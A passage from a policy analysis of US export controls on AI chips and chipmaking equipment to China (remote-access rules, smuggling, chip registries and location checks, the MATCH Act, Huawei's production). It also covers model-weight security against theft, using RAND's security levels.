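BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The law firm therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. A court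 could take the agency's support for the bill as evidence that it needed a new law. A similar objection applies to the claim about the 2023 rule, since BIS now wants companies to report themselves for arrangements that many thought were legal.

Another possible weakness is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of enforcing the rule, did not write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Much will depend on Commerce Secretary Howard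 Lutnick, who has wide discretion over which buyers need closer checks, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026).

The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and breaking agreements between the two countries, and promised to take necessary measures, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, a report in Ukrainian. VOA reported that month that the two leaders had nonetheless agreed on human control of military AI. On 1 December, after the summit, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) still described the rule as in effect.

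### How rivals still get computing power

Chinese companies can get advanced computing power from abroad by smuggling chips, renting them or buying them under licence. They can also design chips at home and have a foreign factory make them, but the November rule restricts this too.

Smuggling usually involves a company in a third country that buys chips for a data centre there and sends some of them on. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would amount to 2.2 billion TPP, almost three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to an ordinary country. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement improved from one year to the next.

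Renting chips avoids the risks of smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute made this estimate before the new rule could have had any effect.

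If China lost a quarter of its compute, the American compute advantage would rise by a third. Under the earlier formula for converting compute into a lead, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, this would lengthen the lead by about 1.3 months. Losing a third of its compute would lengthen it by about 1.8 months. These figures are too high if BIS grants many licences or customers move to smaller providers. They may be too low for the largest training runs, because the rented chips are often newer than those in China and harder to replace.

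Licensed sales could cancel the gain. If China lost the rented quarter of its compute, importing enough H200s to add a third to the remainder would restore the original total. So far this seems unlikely, since Singh writes that Nvidia has lost access to the Chinese domestic market. But the January policy still allows such sales, and if China started buying, a government that tracked only smuggling would miss a much larger flow of chips.

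#### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The remote-access rule followed within days.

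According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the government had previously investigated Megaspeed for smuggling until Nvidia intervened, and the administration resisted tougher rules because it wanted to keep the AI boom going and improve relations with Beijing. Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have restricted its purchases without new regulation.

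If these accounts are right, the failure in this case was mainly a lack of political will, and a stricter rule might not have prevented it. However, the diversion remains an allegation, and at least part of Megaspeed's rental business may have been legal under BIS's earlier advice. The case also shows a conflict of interest in the controls, which rely on Nvidia to investigate its own customers even though it loses a sale whenever it finds something wrong. The new presumption of knowledge gives sellers a reason to look harder, if BIS is willing to penalise them.

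### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and owners would have to report any sale or move. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check a random sample of its registered chips instead of counting them all. If a centre claimed to have 10,000 chips but had secretly sold 200, the chance that all 150 chips in a random sample were there would be about 0.98^150, or 5%. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of discovering that chips were missing.

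Parts of such a system are starting to appear. The monthly reports on chips going to American-owned data centres in the five added countries will give BIS a partial record. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tang reports that a proposal in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

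A registry only works if inspectors can enter the data centres. American officials have no right to enter one in Malaysia without the consent of the Malaysian government, which may value the business more than American controls. A registry that starts in 2027 will also miss chips that disappeared earlier. Inspectors have to verify each chip's identity electronically, because a serial number on a label is easy to copy.

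Location checks could replace some site visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Johor. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

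A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because network congestion can delay a signal from nearby. Regulators would have to decide how many slow or missing replies justify an inspection. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to reply from Singapore while the chip ran in China. Older chips may need new software before they can take part, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional location software, which helps honest operators but doesn't cover the ones that regulators worry about.

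Location checks can also deter buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and security risks in its H20 chip. Any mandatory check would strengthen the case for buying Chinese chips.

Neither a registry nor a location check would reveal remote access. The Malaysian data centre could pass every inspection while a Chinese laboratory used all its chips over the network. To detect that, regulators need the customer records that the November rule requires suppliers to collect, but customers can use shell companies to hide their identities.

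### Do the controls slow China down?

Several Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research.

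Companies have an interest in making such statements, because a shortage excuses a weaker model and helps them argue for state support. But their behaviour also suggests a shortage. National Law Review describes how imports of advanced chips rose in Malaysia and neighbouring countries as the controls cut off direct sales to China. Chinese companies would hardly have gone to the trouble of getting chips through other countries if they could get enough at home.

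Epoch AI and AISI found Chinese models to be only months behind, which is the strongest evidence that the controls have failed. However, the formula predicts a gap of roughly that size even if the chip shortage is severe. At fifteenfold annual growth, a fivefold advantage in compute gives a lead of only about seven months.

The small gap between Chinese and American models is also a poor guide to what strict controls would achieve, because China has never faced them. Its laboratories trained on H800s bought legally, on H20s and on rented chips, and some may have used the outputs of American models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200), which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. If he is right, these models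 are close to the frontier partly because their developers had access to advanced chips despite the controls. He based the claim on his own research and did not establish whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

A chip shortage can do harm that tests of a laboratory's best model don't show. The laboratory can concentrate its chips on one impressive model and have little left for serving customers or trying out new ideas. Lin complained of a problem of this kind. The shortage might lead to high prices, limits on use or slower later research before it affects benchmark scores.

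The February 2027 deadline will provide a rough test, since many Chinese customers could lose their rented compute at about the same time. But a change of one or two months in the lead would be hard to detect, because AISI's estimate of the lead spans a three-month range. Officials would learn more from tracking compute, for example by comparing rental prices in Southeast Asia with those elsewhere or counting the large training runs Chinese laboratories do on foreign chips.

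### Lost sales, self-sufficiency and unclear aims

Chipmakers object that the controls reduce their funding for research. SIA (2024), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, told BIS that foreign markets account for 75% of American chip sales and that companies need this income for research and investment. The figure covers all chips and all foreign countries, so it greatly overstates the sales at risk from controls on AI chips for China. How much Nvidia loses also depends on supply. When factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, a chip that China can't buy goes to another customer, and research funding falls little. The objection is stronger when chips are plentiful, or when controls cover so many countries that buyers start looking for other suppliers.

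Huang and others at Nvidia argued that America should sell chips to China to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On this view, the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips then improve. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software.

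GZERO Media replies that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that more sales would make China give up its ambitions. But the controls may still speed up Chinese investment, because a guaranteed home market makes it safer for Huawei to expand. A government might accept that if Huawei can't produce enough good chips for some years, which depends on its access to manufacturing equipment. The controls would be harder to justify if the lead they provided only became useful after Huawei had caught up.

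The third criticism, from Toner, is that nobody has agreed what the controls are for. The official reasons have varied. In 2022 and 2023 BIS emphasised Chinese military modernisation. For the November rule it cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS also says it wants the world to adopt American technology.

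These aims require different rules. To keep chips out of weapons programmes, officials would focus on who the users are and what they do, while to preserve a lead in AI they would have to limit China's total compute, whoever uses it. The current rules serve neither aim well. If BIS approves, China may import up to half as many H200s as are sold in America, yet a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 758 of them to a Chinese company.

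Defenders could answer that America can sell China older chips to earn money and keep it somewhat dependent, while withholding the newest. The January policy follows this logic, because its ceiling of 21,000 TPP allows the H200 but not the B200. But the ceiling applies to each chip, and buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. About 2.3 H200s match the TPP of one B200. If the aim is to preserve a lead, the government also has to limit how many older chips China can buy, and that limit should depend on how much compute China already has. The present cap depends instead on how many H200s American customers buy.

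## Cutting rivals off from the means to make chips

China makes AI chips as well as importing them. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, produces them. If the two companies could make as many good chips as Chinese laboratories want, a ban on Nvidia's products would have little effect on China. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict China's access to the machines, parts and memory needed to make chips. The first such controls on equipment date from 2019, three years before the ones on AI chips, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS.

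### The supply chain and its narrowest points

Engineers design AI chips with software that comes mainly from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a division of Germany's Siemens. For a few weeks in 2025 the US government required licences to sell this software to China, then dropped the requirement. Restricting software sales is a weak form of long-term pressure because customers can keep using or copying the versions they have.

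A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and a third machine etches away the unwanted material. Applied Materials and Lam Research in America and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching. ASML, a Dutch company, makes most lithography machines, and its main competitors, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese. TSMC of Taiwan runs the most advanced foundries and makes Nvidia's chips.

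The last step is packaging, in which a company mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC leads here too, but China has large packaging companies, and the work needs less precision than printing the circuits. Nearly all HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain because ASML is the only company that supplies the machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it can print much finer lines. Anyone who wanted to copy an EUV machine would also have to copy the work of ASML's suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's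 new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

A factory without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one pattern into several DUV exposures. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips this way. But each extra exposure takes time and adds small alignment errors that can ruin the chip. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC therefore needs about two wafers to get as many working chips as another foundry gets from one. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Nvidia's last 7-nanometre AI chip was the A100, released in 2020.

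High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is almost as narrow a chokepoint. It supplies an AI processor with data through thousands of parallel connections. Manufacturers thin memory chips and bond them into a vertical stack, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond succeeded 95% of the time, only about two-thirds of eight-layer stacks would work. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

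### Why the controls need allies

The United States can directly regulate American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands to control lithography machines, Japan for etching tools and light sources, South Korea for memory and Taiwan for foundries. The foreign direct product rule gives it a legal claim over many of these countries' goods. That claim is much easier to enforce if the other government agrees, because the United States has no authority over Dutch or Japanese inspectors, customs officers and courts.

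During President Trump's first term, ASML was preparing to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale under its own law. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

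In Taiwan's case, by contrast, the rules already prohibited the trade, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC still made Huawei nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the finished chips. McGuire thinks that most or even all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may have used dies made in Taiwan. If so, Huawei's recent output is weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

China buys chipmaking equipment from US allies whose export rules are looser. The Dutch extended their controls to the best DUV machines in 2023 but left most others on sale. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, Hindustan Times reports, and Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over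 ASML export controls* (2026).

The controls have a similar gap in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from maintaining machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. Engineers from those two companies work at the factories full time, calibrating tools and replacing parts. The American companies therefore lose the servicing income, but the factories keep running.

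#### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's two parts. The first would ban exports of DUV immersion machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips, to anywhere in China. The second would have officials deny licences by default for equipment, spare parts and technical support going to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong and all their subsidiaries.

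Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, or up to about eight months with extensions. If they refused, the United States would impose the controls on their companies itself. Amuse on X, a newsletter, objects that this would weaken President Trump as a negotiator by fixing in advance what an ally has to concede. As a counterexample, it cites September 2024, when the Dutch government updated its own controls and took over the licensing of two models of DUV lithography machine from Washington.

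European governments object to being compelled. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, summarised Politico's reporting in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also said that European controls had no leakage. That may be true, since ASML's DUV sales were mostly legal, but the bill's sponsors want to stop legal sales too.

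By 4 December the bill had cleared the last obstacle to its inclusion in the final text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that two bills on finished chips would go into the same package. The toolmaking bill was not yet law, and the Dutch prime minister planned to raise it with Trump in mid-December. Congress had also softened the part on servicing, so that foreign companies would need American permission to maintain restricted tools instead of being banned from doing so. The effect will depend on how many licences the administration grants.

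#### What a servicing ban might do

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without foreign maintenance. IO+ forecasts a milder effect, with yields starting to fall after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop production, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers of replacements are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear from the bill whether they could still deliver. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply the lasers instead. A ban could also help China learn how the machines work. One lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local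 staff and take the machines apart.

China makes few lithography machines of its own. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* puts domestic production at about five DUV machines a year. At that rate, replacing 340 machines would take 68 years. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has confirmed that the leading Chinese scanner is being used in production. China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

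### How much computing power Huawei produces

Anthropic, arguing for tighter controls, writes that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from a scenario in McGuire's analysis that is deliberately generous to Huawei. He multiplied the number of chips each company might make by each chip's total processing performance, using the companies' published plans. His median case assumes half as many Huawei chips, which halves Huawei's share.

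| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median case | about 2.5% | about 2% | about 1% |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | about 5% | about 4% | about 2% |

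Huawei's share falls even though its output doubles every year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes about 40% as many chips as Nvidia, but the average Huawei chip does only about a twentieth of the work.

A 25-fold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 14 months under the earlier formula, if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Measured leads are mostly shorter, which suggests that Chinese laboratories still get much of their compute from foreign chips. The comparison is rough because it sets one year's production by two companies against all the chips each country has accumulated.

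McGuire left out other manufacturers, including Google, whose chips would add about a third to Nvidia's total, and China's Cambricon, which would add perhaps an eighth to Huawei's. He also relied on advertised speeds, although DeepSeek found the Ascend 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. Both choices make China look stronger than it is. But Huawei has moved faster than he expected. He assumed the Ascend 960 would arrive in the last quarter of 2027, and ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report, now gives early 2027 for the first version. If half of the four million chips in the high case were 960s twice as powerful as the 950, Huawei's share in 2027 would rise from 2% to 3%.

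Sales give a rough check on the number of chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That would be $6,000 per chip in the high case of two million chips, but in September Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for its Ascend 950DT. Even allowing for cheaper models, older contracts and chips that Huawei keeps for itself, the median case looks more plausible than the high case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* supports a higher estimate, counting 1.65 million AI chips delivered by all Chinese makers. However, many of those will have been weaker than an Ascend 910C, and some may contain dies from Taiwan.

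#### The memory shortage

A shortage of HBM may now limit Huawei more than SMIC's capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips needed at most 20,000. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. Since each 910C uses two dies, more than half of the dies would have gone unused.

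Prices suggest the shortage continued in 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, says Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months because HBM had become so expensive.

Huawei now designs its own HBM. The Russian report *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) gives a planned speed of 9.6 terabytes per second for the Ascend 960's memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. But Huawei has no memory factory and has not said who makes its HBM, and its chosen bonding method could lead to low yields and high costs. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of an advanced type of HBM. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan, nearly $20 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, so a lack of money is unlikely to hold it back. If CXMT or Huawei's unnamed supplier reached mass production, Huawei could finish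 many more chips without any improvement in lithography.

### When China might no longer need foreign chips

The broker Bernstein forecasts the earliest end to China's AI chip shortage. According to Forkast, it expects domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028, and domestic companies to supply 55% of China's AI chips in 2027, up from 17% in 2023. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* reports that Morgan Stanley expects domestic suppliers to meet 86% of demand by 2030. McGuire expects the shortage to last for the foreseeable future and calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

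The banks and McGuire disagree partly because the banks compare Chinese supply with what Chinese customers will buy, while McGuire compares it with American supply. Chinese cloud companies spend about a seventh as much on AI data centres as American ones, partly because they can't get the chips. China could therefore satisfy its own market in 2028 and still have a small fraction of America's compute. Nvidia would have lost China as a customer, but America could still have its lead. The ratio of the two countries' compute is a much better measure of whether export controls preserve that lead than Huawei's market share.

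Many who publish or quote estimates have a stake in them. Nvidia's case for selling to China is stronger if Huawei looks like a serious competitor, while Anthropic gains if the controls look effective. McGuire wrote his analysis to oppose the sale of H200s. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%, so ASML has reason to stress how quickly China would replace its machines. Because Huawei wants customers to trust its chips, its admissions of weakness are more informative than its boasts. Its chairman Eric Xu said in October that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but that Huawei can't make enough to meet demand there.

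### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Anthropic argues that China would have built its own chip industry whatever America did. It notes that the Made in China 2025 industrial plan and the state's chip investment fund both began years before the controls, and it cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the push for self-sufficiency. However, early plans don't show that China would have tried equally hard without the controls. Of the nearly $100 billion that CNAS counts in the state fund, Beijing raised $48 billion in May 2024, after the controls began.

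Critics such as Nvidia reply that the controls send customers to Chinese suppliers. Bernstein estimates that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment supplied under a tenth of their home market in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026. Huawei's AI chip revenue was on course to grow by 60% in a year. DeepSeek has released tools that help other developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, and each company that switches makes switching easier for the next.

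Beijing drove some of this shift in demand. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began steering companies towards domestic chips after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in 2025. McGuire thinks China refused the H20 to pressure Washington into allowing sales of better chips. Whatever China's motive, lifting an American control does not by itself bring customers back. When Washington allowed the H200, Nvidia shipped only a few, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

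Restrictions on finished chips guarantee Huawei a market, whereas restrictions on equipment limit what it can produce for that market. From 2022 to 2024 China could not legally buy the best AI chips but could buy DUV machines in large numbers, which is probably the worst combination for a government that fears Chinese self-sufficiency. Selling chips and withholding equipment would hold back Chinese chipmakers more, but it would also give Chinese laboratories compute immediately.

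A longer data series, broken down by type of tool, could narrow the dispute. Bernstein's figures for toolmakers start in 2021, so they can't show whether the Chinese share was already rising at the same rate before the controls. If Chinese suppliers gained as much market share in tools that America never restricted, industrial policy is more likely than the controls to be the cause. The MATCH Act could provide such a comparison, because Congress dropped cryogenic etching tools from its nationwide ban but kept DUV lithography machines. The comparison would be imperfect, since Chinese companies are already close to the frontier in etching and far behind in lithography.

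Spending and market share measure how hard China is trying, and the controls might well increase both while reducing what China gets for the money. Researchers would learn more from the number of working Ascend chips per wafer and of HBM stacks Chinese factories produce. If SMIC's yield stays near 40% after several more years of heavy investment, the equipment controls are probably delaying China by more time than the extra effort saves.

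## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Controls on chips and equipment can leave a rival with a small fraction of the leader's computing power, but they don't stop the rival from stealing the leader's models and methods.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid this cost, but they still need the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights, and chips to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that thieves can also remove many of the safeguards, because these are often part of the weights.

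A stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A rival that stole this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its later models much more useful.

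Suppose the leader has a million chips and the thief has 10,000. If the thief steals the weights, it has the leader's best model but can run only a hundredth as many copies. If it instead steals a method that makes training twice as efficient, its 10,000 chips can train models as well as 20,000 would have before.

The earlier formula can be used to estimate roughly how each theft affects the lead. It assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, which matches the historical rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage in chips gives a lead of about 20 months.

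| Months after the theft | Lead without a theft | Lead if the rival stole weights | Lead if the rival stole the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 months | None | 17 months |
| 6 | 20 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| 12 | 20 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 24 | 20 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The stolen model doesn't improve, so the leader moves ahead of it again. After 20 months the rival's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the theft no longer matters. The stolen method shortens the lead by only three months, but the effect lasts until the method stops being useful or the rival would have found it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can take from a few weeks to years. If the rival would have discovered the method six months later, for example, the theft helps it for only six months.

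The table treats the theft of weights and the theft of research secrets as separate, but weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A rival could also keep level with the leader indefinitely by stealing each new model. The gain from a stolen method depends on having the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a group without them could still sell the method to a state that has them.

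Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips, because its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones after using about a tenth of the compute. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3 left out earlier experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

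### RAND's five security levels

A government that wants to prevent such thefts must decide which attackers its laboratories should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that most later assessments use. Each level is a set of defences meant to stop one class of attacker. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about which attacks were feasible for attackers with different resources.

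Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the scale from model weights to research secrets. The defences and costs in the table come mainly from their version.

| Level | Attacker | Main defences | Time and inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encrypted disks, email security | Minimal |
| SL2 | A capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, access according to role, staff training | Low, mostly ordinary good practice |
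| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Divided networks, screening and monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research | Six to 12 months for weights; noticeable limits on daily work |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, two-person access, checks on hardware suppliers and foreign travel | Long preparation; changes how the whole organisation works |
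| SL5 | A thousand leading experts with years, up to $1 billion and a top spy service behind them | Complete isolation from outside networks, government-style vetting, separate suppliers, no remote work | Years of preparation, probably with government help |

Attackers at neighbouring levels differ greatly in strength. When it announced the first study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, while the best-resourced state would have more than 80%. The levels are cumulative because an attacker who can't get past one defence, such as excellent encryption, will look for another way in, such as bribing an engineer to copy the file.

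The most capable states can each mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Each costs up to $10 million, about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so theft is much cheaper than training even for a state that could buy the chips. States can afford only a handful of the operations that SL5 is meant to stop, but the weights of the world's best model could well be worth one.

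RAND describes the first four security levels as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Some of the defences it recommended against the strongest states were not yet feasible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard specifically for AI data centres, intended to be easy to update and to slow research as little as possible.

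Most companies could begin with simpler improvements. RAND's first report recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and paying outsiders to test the defences. It also recommended confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. None of its seven priority measures was widespread at the time, but RAND thought companies could adopt them all within a year.

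### Developers' security in 2026

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3. Either way, they are at least one level short of stopping routine operations by leading spy services.

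Anthropic largely agrees. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The admission about insiders may mean that Anthropic also falls short of SL3, which should prevent theft even by a senior researcher.

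Anthropic uses a separate scale with a similar name, AI Safety Levels (ASL). It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the standard proved feasible. ASL-3 also includes measures against misuse, such as filters for questions about biological weapons, and meeting it doesn't show that a company has reached RAND's SL3.

Among other developers, some promise to protect their weights from criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One company promised in its safety framework to adopt controls that would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". A government can't tell from such a promise when the company will be able to prevent theft by a foreign spy service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework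 no marks for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since made SL3 easier to check by turning it into 262 specific controls that an inspector can look for at a company. The controls are adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and cover 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A company with all 262 controls is still prepared only for attacks by criminals and insiders.

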